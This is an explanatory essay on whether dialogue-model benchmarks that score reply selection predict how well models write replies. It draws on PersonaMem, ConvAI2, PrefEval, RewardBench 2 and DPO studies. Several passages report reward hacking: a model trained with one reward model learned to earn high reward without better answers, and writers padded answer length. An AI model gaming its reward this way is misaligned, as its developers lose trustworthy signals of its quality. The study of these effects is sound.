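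Most of these models did worse than random guessing, so something must have steered them towards wrong replies. The experiment didn't isolate a cause, but the models may have looked for the reply with the most familiar details. PersonaMem's distractors are based on outdated or irrelevant facts about the user, so they are likely to mention things from the history. For most other question types, the gold reply mentions the history too, so a model using this strategy would do well on them and badly on questions that ask for something new. Comparing the options side by side can't be the whole cause, because the questions that ask for something new were also among the hardest under likelihood scoring, where the model sees one reply at a time.

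The way the researchers filtered the questions may have contributed to the low scores. They removed every question that "the model" could answer correctly without context, so that the rest would require the history. As a result, that model's answer without context is wrong on every remaining question. If the history doesn't help, the model may repeat that wrong answer and score well below 25%. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the filter was probably GPT-4o, which generated the data, and GPT-4o scored 24% on these questions, better than most of the other models.

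The questions may also be faulty. The paper prints the same writing instructions for this type as for questions about the user's latest preference. Those instructions require a recommendation that matches the preference and don't mention novelty. If the researchers actually used them, some of the replies marked correct may not be new ideas. A score of 18% is therefore poor evidence that the models can't suggest a new restaurant.

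### What testers can do

Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting the context-free baseline next to the main score. Suppose a model scores 70% with the conversation and 56% without it. It beats chance by 45 points but the baseline by only 14. The model may still have followed the conversation on more than 14% of the items, because it may have used the conversation on items it could also have answered correctly without it. The baseline shows how much of the score the model could have got from shortcuts, which may be more than it actually did.

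The baseline also can't reveal a shortcut that requires the context. With the conversation hidden, BERT's tendency to choose repeated lines wouldn't show, because the candidates would have nothing to repeat. To find such a shortcut, testers have to suspect a particular cue and add a distractor that exploits it, as Whang and colleagues did.

Other remedies change the items. Balepur and colleagues advise testers to produce the correct and incorrect options in the same way, so that style doesn't reveal the answer. They also suggest pairs of items modelled on Winograd schemas, which are test questions in which a small change to a sentence changes the correct answer. In one version of Maya's conversation, every hotel is full and the gold reply offers her the sofa. In the other, she has a room across town but no way to get there, and the gold reply offers her a lift. Because both versions have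 the same candidates, a model that ignores the conversation will choose the same reply both times and get at most one right. It scores zero if the tester gives credit only for complete pairs. A model that merely links "no way to get there" with "lift" would still pass.

Removing items that a model can solve without the context, as both versions of PersonaMem do, is easier to apply to thousands of questions. But a model that guesses at random on 100 sound four-option items will get about 25 right, and the filter will wrongly remove them. The filter may also keep a flawed item because the model happened to miss the cue, or because only a stronger model would notice it. Running the check several times reduces the effect of luck. For PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues combined several votes from GPT-5 at each stage of filtering, and only about 30% of the questions passed every stage.

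Models still seem to benefit from guessing what kind of person the user is when they answer the surviving questions. They averaged 48.9% when a user's preference fitted a stereotype about people like them, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Jiang and colleagues think the models rely on what is common in the population instead of what the user has said. Hiding the whole history can't filter out questions open to this kind of guessing, because a model needs some of the history to learn who the user is. It can then guess the preference from the user's age or job without finding the conversation that revealed it.

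## Does a model that picks well also write well?

Even a selection test without shortcuts measures only how well a model picks replies, while most chatbots write them. The score could still be useful for judging writing in two ways. It could rank models correctly by how well they write. It could also predict how often a model writes a good reply, so that a model that picks the gold reply 80% of the time would write a good one about 80% of the time.

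A multiple-choice test can rank chatbots correctly but overstate how accurately they answer without options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about one day's BBC news, once with five options and once with none. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three judge models graded the answers. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

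Guessing explains only a small part of the gap. With five options, chatbots that could answer 84% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 87%, and 84% is still 13 points above the score without options. The gap also varies by model, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't convert one score into the other. GPT-4o mini lost 22 points without the options, while Gemini 3 Pro lost only 11.

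News questions have one right answer, though, and a conversation has many good replies. The evidence on conversation is less tidy.

### Ratings of the chatbots in ConvAI2

The 2018 ConvAI2 competition collected both hits@1 scores, which measure response selection, and human ratings of conversations. Paid workers chatted with each finalist for four to six turns, then rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4. Five systems, including the organisers' baseline, have both scores.

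| System | How it replies | Hits@1, 20 candidates | Enjoyment (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | Writes | 17.1% | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | Writes | 80.7% | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | Picks | 64.8% | 2.44 |
| Organisers' baseline | Picks | 55.2% | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | Writes | 13.8% | 2.33 |

Lost in Conversation won the competition, although it picked the gold reply only 12 percentage points more often than chance. Hugging Face, which picked it nearly five times as often as Lost in Conversation did, came second. The difference in their ratings was statistically significant, and two annotators who scored a sample of the conversations blind also preferred Lost in Conversation. Human chat partners scored 3.48 in the competition's ratings.

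The annotators often complained that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. Dinan and colleagues tentatively conclude that this habit lowered its rating. Hits@1 can't detect such a habit because it scores each reply separately, and the conversation before that reply is between two people, so it never includes the model's own earlier replies.

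The hits@1 column also partly reflects how the teams built their systems. Dinan and colleagues describe Hugging Face's entry as a network with two "heads", or output parts, and say the team chose to generate replies instead of retrieving them. Its 80.7% therefore probably came from a part of the network that did not generate its replies. The other two systems with high scores were retrieval chatbots, which only pick replies. Little Baby beat the baseline by almost ten points on hits@1, yet people enjoyed the two equally.

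Five systems are too few for a useful correlation. The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.36, but the Pearson correlation is −0.21, so even the sign depends on the formula. Removing one system, Lost in Conversation, would raise the rank correlation to 0.95. Dinan and colleagues warn that the competition didn't produce enough data to measure the relationship in depth.

The way finalists were chosen may also have lowered the correlation between picking and enjoyment. A team advanced if it did well on any one of three automatic measures, so a model that picked poorly had to do well on another measure to reach the final. Lost in Conversation, for example, had the third-best F1. Entries that were weak on every measure received no human ratings, and including them would probably have raised the correlation.

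ConvAI2 shows that a chatbot with a much higher selection score isn't necessarily more enjoyable, but it can't show how often the higher scorer fails to be. Sato and colleagues' experiments, which compared only generative models and scored them all by likelihood, found a moderate to fairly strong positive relationship.

### A correlation over many conditions

A fairer comparison gives the same models the same requests in both formats. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, using the PrefEval benchmark. In a typical case, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The benchmark has 1,000 such pairs of preference and request across 20 topics, with up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the two.

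In the written version, the model writes its own answer to the request. Claude 3 Sonnet then judges whether the answer respects the preference and is helpful. The researchers checked 200 of these judgments and found errors in 5%. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks from four options, one that fits the preference and three that conflict with it.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the two formats and suggest the four-option version as a cheaper substitute. Each point in the correlation is one combination of a model, a prompting method and a conversation length, averaged over the topics. Six models, five methods and twelve lengths would make 360 points, but the real number is probably lower because only two of the models appear in the written results for the longest conversations.

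The points differ in conversation length and prompt as well as in model. Both scores tend to fall as the conversation gets longer and rise when the prompt includes a reminder to consider the user's preferences. These effects can produce a high correlation even if the models rank differently in the two formats, as in this invented example.

| Conversation | Model | Right option picked | Good replies written |
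|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A | 90% | 80% |
| Short | B | 95% | 75% |
| Long | A | 50% | 10% |
| Long | B | 55% | 5% |

The correlation over the four rows is 0.98. But at both lengths B picks better and A writes better, so a tester who used the four-option scores to find the better writer would choose wrongly each time.

In PrefEval, when the prompt gave the models no help, Claude 3 Sonnet seemed clearly better than Claude 3 Haiku at picking responses but not at writing them. After ten turns of unrelated chat, Sonnet picked the right option 74% of the time and Haiku 59%. Sonnet's written answers respected the user's preference 13% of the time and Haiku's 16%. After 70 turns, Sonnet was nine points ahead at picking and one point behind at writing. The differences in writing are too small to show that Haiku was better at it.

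The formats also disagree about which prompting method works best. The next table gives Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy with each method.

| Method | Picks, 10 turns | Writes, 10 turns | Picks, 70 turns | Writes, 70 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 74% | 13% | 57% | 8% |
| Reminder to consider preferences | 96% | 99% | 90% | 87% |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 77% | 93% | 53% | 63% |
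| Worked examples with reasoning | 90% | 79% | 82% | 34% |
| Prompt repeats the five most relevant exchanges | 97% | 92% | 88% | 78% |

After ten turns, self-criticism raised accuracy by 80 points on written answers but by only three on the four-option test. After 70 turns, worked examples scored 29 points higher than self-criticism on the four-option test and 29 points lower on written answers. A developer who used the four-option test to choose between these two methods would have picked the one that produced much worse written answers. Both tests show that a simple reminder works well and that giving no help is a poor choice for written answers.

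The two formats differ even more in absolute scores. With about 84,000 tokens between the preference and the request, and no help from the prompt, Sonnet picked the right option 53% of the time and Haiku 46%. With about 100,000 tokens in between, only 8% of Sonnet's written answers and 7% of Haiku's respected the preference.

Part of this gap comes from the design. A model that ignored the user would score about 25% by guessing among four options but close to zero in writing, because Zhao and colleagues wrote the requests so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. Even so, to reach 53%, a model would have to know the answer to about 37% of the questions and guess the rest, and 37% is still far above the 8% in writing.

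The 0.73 therefore shows that conditions that make picking harder tend to make writing harder too. A tester would have to compare the models separately at each length and with each prompting method to find out whether the formats rank them alike. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) makes a similar separation, measuring first whether a model's scores in two formats rise and fall together during training, and then whether the formats put eight models in the same order.

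### Training on one format

Jiang and colleagues also report a strong correlation between results on the four-option and open-ended versions of PersonaMem-v2, but they give no number for it. The comparison covers six OpenAI models, each tested with a shorter and a longer history, so it has at most twelve data points. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat, which is one of the six models, graded the open-ended answers. The correlation might not hold with another judge or with models from other companies.

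GPT-5-Chat scored about 46% in both formats, but that is a weaker result on multiple choice, where guessing alone earns 25%.

Their training experiment is more informative because it varies the training questions and then measures both skills. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. After training on 80% multiple-choice and 20% open-ended questions, it scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on open-ended questions. The same amount of training on multiple choice alone left its open-ended accuracy 13.1% lower than the mix did. Training on open-ended questions alone left its multiple-choice accuracy 18.2% lower and its open-ended accuracy 3.7% lower.

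Training in one format therefore didn't fully carry over to the other. The last result also suggests that some multiple-choice training helps writing. Jiang and colleagues think this is because marking an option right or wrong gives a more reliable reward than a judge model's rating. The experiment used a single small model, but it gives testers a reason to check whether a model with a high four-option score was trained on such questions.

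### Ranking accuracy and win rate

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on pairs of replies, one of which people had preferred. They compared the models' *ranking accuracy* with their *win rate*. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This is likelihood scoring with two candidates, so guessing scores 50%. Win rate is how often a judge prefers the reply the model writes to one written by another model.

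Most of the models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. On one set of pairs, four chat models with about seven billion parameters each scored 53% or 54% using the average log-probability per token, and 40% to 42% using the sum. The sum probably gave scores below chance because it penalises long replies, which people tend to prefer. Even with the average, models trained on human preferences were hardly better than chance at picking the preferred reply.

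The training method partly explains this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, compares the model with its own starting point:

m = [log p(w) − log p(l)] − [log p₀(w) − log p₀(l)]

loss = −log σ(βm)

Here w is the preferred reply, l is the rejected one, p₀ is the model before training, and β is a setting the developer chooses. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which means increasing m.

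Suppose the starting model gives the preferred reply a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training moves these to −55 and −45. The difference between them has risen from −20 to −10, so m is 10. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, yet the model still assigns the rejected reply a higher probability. It would rank this pair correctly only once m exceeded 20 and the loss fell below 0.13.

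In practice, training mostly stopped before that point. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, the version with the lowest loss on new data had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start.

Chen and colleagues then tracked the same model's writing during training, using GPT-4 to judge 500 of its replies at a time. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A second experiment, which varied how strongly the starting model influenced training, gave a similar result. The two measures moved together while the model's weights were close to their starting values, and in opposite directions when the weights were further away. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the two probabilities too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired earlier.

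The win-rate experiments used one small model and prompts from its own training data, so a larger model might have a different turning point or none. But they show that the relationship between picking well and writing well can reverse within a single model. A developer who kept the version with the highest ranking accuracy could end up with one that writes worse than an earlier version.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) adds a more general objection. Ranking accuracy uses fixed pairs of replies, and the model might almost never write either one. If so, how it ranks them may have little to do with what a user sees.

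### Picking the better of two replies

Current models can also pick by reading two replies and naming the better one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested whether models that do this well also write well. They ranked 15 models on both skills, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. For writing, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. For judging, the models chose the better answer in each of the same pairs, and their scores measured how often they agreed with GPT-4o, after correcting for chance.

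The two rankings were very similar. The Spearman correlation was 0.84 on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval, many of them open-ended, and 0.97 on the 500 harder, more technical requests of Arena-Hard. It was 0.94 on a third set with a more balanced mix of requests.

These figures depend on which pairs the researchers kept. They showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if its preference changed with the order. This removed 58% of the AlpacaEval items and 51% of the Arena-Hard ones. Without this step, the correlations were much lower. The two answers in the dropped pairs were presumably about equally good. Conversation produces many such pairs, so the result may apply best to requests where one answer is clearly better.

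GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, so a model that rated answers much as GPT-4o does would do well on both. Liu and colleagues therefore compared their judging test with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Across 23 models, the judging scores combined with those from a separate instruction-following test had a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena ranking. This supports the link using human votes too, although the instruction-following test contributed to that figure.

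The link also appears in tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared how well models solve problems with how well they judge other models' solutions. The correlations were 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for exam questions and 0.90 for programming.

All these studies mix weak and strong models, which makes a high correlation easier to get. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) shows how much this can matter. It measured how consistently models judged contests between other models, and compared this with the judges' own Chatbot Arena ratings. The correlation was 0.91 across all the judges, but about 0.75 within the weak and middle groups and 0.12 among the strongest models.

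Any selection score could show a similar drop in correlation, although consistency isn't the same as picking the right reply, and a correlation within a smaller group is less precise. Developers usually need a benchmark to compare two strong models, since they rarely need one to know that a leading model writes better than a tiny one. A correlation across the whole range of models is little help in judging how well a score compares strong ones.

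### Picking replies for another model

Selection scores are also used when one model picks and another writes. A *reward model* scores a reply to a request. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several drafts, or to train a chatbot by rewarding high-scoring replies. They usually test reward models by response selection, which raises the question of whether a reward model that does better on these tests also leads to better replies from the chatbot.

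Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 requests on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most requests come with one correct reply and three wrong ones. The researchers then used the reward models in both ways.

In one test, the language model Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each question in seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, and each of 113 reward models chose one. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. This is strong evidence that RewardBench 2 scores predict performance on this task, but the task is itself a form of selection. The reward model only has to recognise a good answer among the 16, and Tulu 3 8B writes the answers in every case.

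The result was different when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the writer, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Before training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The weakest reward models produced weaker writers, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 at picking responses on RewardBench 2 produced writers of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that the same model reached with DPO.

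Reward models that were good at picking responses improved a language model's writing only when they suited that language model. Results were much worse when the reward model had started from a different version of the language model or had trained on different kinds of request. In those cases, some of the reward models that picked best failed to improve the writing. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the top-ranked reward model itself.

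Two reward models with similar selection scores can have opposite effects on the model they train. In *R-Align* (2026), Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B performed about equally well on several selection benchmarks. Each then guided the training of the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, Qwen3-8B kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. With RRM-32B, its performance collapsed because it had learned to earn high rewards without writing better answers, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

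A writer model can sometimes earn a higher reward by making its answers longer without making them better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make the writer produce longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable and gave the best results on Arena-Hard. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was a useful guide to reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't always lead to better writing. A selection test with fixed replies can miss a reward model's bias toward length, because the writer keeps changing its replies in response to the reward.

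In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) use "proxy gap" for the difference between how accurately a reward model picks replies and how well the model it trains writes them. They tried to narrow this gap with a more specific test. For each of 2,830 requests, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Reward models' scores on this test predicted the results of choosing among drafts and of PPO training better than scores on an earlier personalised benchmark did.

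Some of that improvement follows from the design, since the researchers also used the users' personal criteria to grade the final replies. A selection test should predict writing quality better when the same criteria apply to both. Developers who care about those criteria therefore have a good reason to use such a test.

It is less clear how much the test measures knowledge of the user. In the main comparison, the reward models were given the request and the replies but no information about the person. Gemini 3 Flash still picked the right reply up to 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Human raters had also scored the rejected replies lower for general helpfulness (about 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5) than the chosen ones (4.9 to 5.0). A reward model could therefore do fairly well by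 picking the more helpful reply, without any information about the user.

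## Why can picking and writing come apart?

A generative model spreads its probability over every reply it could write. A selection test scored by likelihood measures only how the model ranks a few listed replies. The reply a user sees depends on how the model distributes the rest of its probability, so its writing can get much better or worse while its test score stays the same.

Suppose that, after Maya's last message, a good model gives "Come to mine" a log-probability of −6, "Oh no, awful" −8 and "Soak them overnight" −19. It picks the right reply, "Come to mine", because that has the highest probability of the three. But when writing freely, it would produce those exact words only about once in 400 tries. The three replies together account for less than 0.3% of its probability, so the test doesn't measure what the model would write the rest of the time.

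### The same choices from a much worse writer

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a construction for image models that also works for dialogue. Take the good model p and mix it with a model that always writes "I don't know", in the proportions 1% and 99%:

m(r|c) = 0.01 × p(r|c) + 0.99 × s(r)

Here s(r) is 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for every other reply. If this stock reply isn't on the list, every candidate keeps exactly 1% of its old probability:

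log m(r|c) = log p(r|c) − log 100 ≈ log p(r|c) − 4.6

| Reply | On the list? | Good model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Come to mine" | Yes | −6.0 | −10.6 |
| "Oh no, awful" | Yes | −8.0 | −12.6 |
| "Soak them overnight" | Yes | −19.0 | −23.6 |
| "I don't know" | No | −7.0 | −0.01 |

The log-probability of every candidate falls by the same 4.6, so the mixture makes the same choice as the good model on every item and has the same Recall@k for every k, even though at least 99% of the replies it writes are "I don't know".

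For images, the argument relies on the loss being relatively small. Theis and colleagues point out that the log-likelihoods of two models on small colour pictures can differ by thousands, so a loss of 4.6 is hardly noticeable. In response selection, the size of the loss doesn't matter, because subtracting the same constant from every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Even a mixture with one part in a million of the good model would make the same choices.

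Averaging per token can change the ranking, because a short reply has fewer tokens to spread the loss over. Suppose the gold reply has four tokens and a log-probability of −4, while a distractor has ten tokens and a log-probability of −12. The good model ranks the gold reply first, at −1.0 per token against −1.2. In the mixture, the averages become −2.15 and −1.66, so the distractor ranks first. This effect lowers the mixture's score only when the gold reply is shorter and its lead is small. It can raise the score when the gold reply is longer.

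A tester could catch this mixture by adding "I don't know" to the answer choices, much as MuTual-plus adds safe replies, but would have to guess which reply the model overuses.

Training on preferences can make a model better at picking the preferred reply but less likely to write it. DPO trains a model to make a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one, and this can happen while both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect with one-word answers in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They showed a small model, OLMo-1B, a statement, asked if it agreed, and trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". Over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from an average of 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. On a test that listed only "No" and "Never", the model would appear to have improved, because "No" had become more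 probable relative to "Never".

The lost probability doesn't always go to harmful responses. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, though much of it went to other spellings of "yes". But in a more realistic experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues found that the preferred reply tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two replies are more similar. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data largely prevented the drop in refusals. So the close comparisons that make a selection test demanding may be risky as training data.

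Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, changed the training method to keep the preferred reply more probable, although this narrowed the gap between it and the rejected reply. Their models wrote better answers than models trained with ordinary DPO, which suggests that the gap matters less than the probability of the preferred reply. *Preference learning made easy* proves that win rate is the only kind of measure based on preference data that accounts for both what people prefer and how often the model writes each reply. Chen and colleagues also do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, and use it only to study how training works.

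### Good writing with a chance-level score

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Theis and colleagues describe a program that stores many training images and outputs one at random. Its images look convincing, but it assigns a very low probability to new real images.

Imagine a dialogue model that answers each context with one of a hundred good replies, chosen at random. The gold reply is only one wording of one thing a person might say, so it isn't among the hundred, and neither are the three distractors. The model gives all four candidates a probability of zero, so it has to pick at random and scores 25%. A real network never gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, but it could split a billionth of its probability arbitrarily among the four candidates and get the same score.

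Sato and colleagues' assumption that a system able to write good replies can also select them is therefore not necessarily true, though it may still be a fair guess about ordinary models. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on small image patches, in which models with higher likelihoods also produced samples that fooled people more often. They warn that this correlation might disappear among models trained for different goals, since all the models in the experiment had learned by maximising likelihood. The dialogue results fit this warning. Sato and colleagues found a positive relationship among generative models trained to predict text, while the reversal that Chen and colleagues observed came from preference training.

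### A list of every possible reply

Lowe and colleagues claim that selection turns into generation once the list contains every possible reply. This holds for a system that always outputs its top-ranked reply, because choosing from the full list is then the same as answering. The full list would also reveal the mixture immediately, with "I don't know" ranked first.

A model can fail at picking and still write mostly correct answers if it samples, meaning that it draws its words at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) uses the example of a question that asks for a noble gas and has seven correct answers. Suppose a model gives each of the seven a probability of 12% and gives the wrong answer, nitrogen, 16%. The model fails the item because nitrogen ranks first in the full list, but 84% of its sampled answers are correct.

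The error can also go the other way. A model might give the right answer a probability of 1% and spread the other 99% over thousands of wrong answers, none of them above 0.5%. It would pass the full-list test but write a wrong answer 99 times out of 100.

In conversation, the full list would also contain every good reply to Maya in every wording, and the test would count all but one of them as wrong.

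### From probabilities to a reply

No system can check every possible reply, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. A model has to build its reply one token at a time, and the developer chooses the procedure for doing this, called the decoding method. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step, but this doesn't always lead to the most probable reply.

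Suppose a model gives "Oh" a 60% probability of being the first word of a reply to Maya, and "Come" 40%. "Oh" leads to ten equally likely replies, so each has a probability of 6%. "Come" leads to "Come to mine" 90% of the time, so that reply has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, so it starts with "Oh" and ends on a 6% reply, although "Come to mine" is six times as probable.

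*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle, to measure how much the decoding method matters. The study sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
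| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |

Each model's probabilities are the same in every row, so a likelihood-based selection test would give it a single score. But greedy decoding was right more than 1.5 times as often as random sampling. It scored only about a point lower than choosing the most probable answer, but these answers were a few words long, and longer replies give greedy decoding more chances to go wrong.

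Likelihood scoring also doesn't test whether the model can start a reply well, because the tester supplies every word of the candidate. For example, the first token of a gold reply might have a probability of one in a thousand, or a log probability of −6.9, followed by nine predictable tokens at −0.3 each. The sum is −9.6, which is higher than the −12 of a distractor with ten tokens at −1.2 each. The model passes the item, although it would begin its own reply that way only once in a thousand conversations.

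### Whose conversation the model continues

The contexts in tests such as ConvAI2's come from conversations between people, but a chatbot in use continues from its own earlier turns, including the bad ones. If each reply had a 5% chance of being poor, regardless of what came before, about 40% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one poor reply. The real share might be lower, because a user can correct a mistake, or higher, because the mistake stays in the context and can lead to more. A selection test on human conversations can't measure either effect.

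This is mainly an argument, since the experiments here don't compare the same model on its own history and on a human one. The closest test is in *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the earlier part of a conversation to lead up to a given line from MuTual-plus, then chose the best continuation. People had first checked that the written part was sound, but the models still often chose wrongly, and people did better on the same questions. However, the models only had to choose after their own text, so the test doesn't measure how the quality of their writing changes over a conversation.

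### Seeing the options

Option-letter scoring measures the probability of a letter given the context and the options. A model can learn to give the correct letter a high probability without making the corresponding reply probable when the options are absent. The options can also supply an idea that the model wouldn't have produced. For example, a model might never offer Maya a sofa when writing its own reply, yet choose that offer from a list.

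*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise words they failed to produce. Six open models were given 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the English words never appeared in 21 attempts. The models then chose from four options, shown in four different orders. Among the English failures with a clear result, they recognised about 11 words for every one they didn't. In Chinese, where they had failed on 57% to 72% of the words, the ratio was about five to one.

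In one case, Qwen2.5-72B had to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times, but chose "unilateralism" when given options, whichever of the four orders they were in. When told that the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples.

A model can also infer which option fits a definition without having linked the definition to the word. To measure this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a wrong one that fit the definition fairly well. The models picked the replacement 28% to 41% of the time. They picked the right word, when it was an option, 48 to 61 percentage points more often, so such inference probably explains only part of their success.

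The first-letter hint is better evidence because the model still has to write the word. The hint raised success on the English failures by 50 points compared with a second try without it, and a wrong letter lowered success. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the letter helped the model retrieve the word or just narrowed its search.

The gap also appears in factual recall and in much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95% to 98% of the facts when given the preceding text, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when asked directly without reasoning first. This count is strict because a model had to reliably answer four questions about each fact, two of them in reverse. If the source text says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse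 question might ask which band played its first gig there. Models were worse at writing answers to reverse questions than to forward ones, but no worse at choosing them from four options.

Gekhman and colleagues found an extreme gap between picking and writing. In 9% of their questions, the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, yet a small classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked it above every wrong answer. Likelihood scoring couldn't do this, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost always has a very low probability. When they asked Gemma 2 9B who makes the Volvo B58 bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the correct "Volvo Buses" almost none, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. When asked whether each answer was true, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being true.

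In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how such gaps arise by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and testing them as they learned. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they learned to produce the answer themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

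GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. It was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013. When it was shown scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. Guessing explains part of the difference, since a model that recognised 68% of the scores and guessed at random on the rest would also reach 84%. That still leaves a gap of 18 points between the 68% recognised and the 50% recalled.

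More reasoning didn't close the gap for GPT-5.4, whereas in Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning let a model recall 40% to 65% of the facts it had stored but couldn't recall directly. These results may not conflict, because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of a model that was already reasoning a little. A question about the exact score of an old game also gives a model little to reason from.

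Further training can create a gap between picking and writing in a finished model. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after extra training in a specialist field, a model's score for written answers on TriviaQA, a general quiz, fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady. Those benchmarks use different questions from TriviaQA, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the model could still recognise the answers it had stopped writing.

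All these experiments use words and facts with one right answer. Davidson and colleagues separate such cases from matters of taste, where a person can recognise great writing without being able to produce it. A reply to Maya involves both. Remembering that a user dislikes jazz is a problem of recall, and the low written scores on PrefEval fit that explanation. Comforting a stranded friend depends less on recalling a fact, and there a model can do better at writing a reply than at picking one.

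### When writing comes out ahead

West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including three dialogue datasets, one of which was MuTual-plus. The models wrote an answer to each item and also chose one from a list. Paid workers accepted or rejected the written answers. For comparison, the workers also judged human-written reference answers and took the multiple-choice test themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse at choosing, and on seven of those 10, both models did.

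"The Generative AI Paradox" argues that GPT-4 is worse at choosing answers than we would expect of a person who wrote as well, because people usually find it harder to write a good answer than to recognise one. The comparison is with people, so a model can fit this pattern even if its multiple-choice score is higher than its writing score.

Selection is also the stricter test, because a choice passes only if it matches the reference, while a written reply passes if the workers find it acceptable. When generating, a model can stick to something safe, and sampling favors replies to which it assigns high probability. In a selection test, the tester chooses the candidates, so the model may have to rank replies it would almost never write.

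Harder distractors can sharply lower a model's accuracy at picking. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained small factual changes. People stayed accurate in both cases. GPT-4 had written the harder wrong summaries itself, from altered articles, so a preference for its own style may explain part of the drop.

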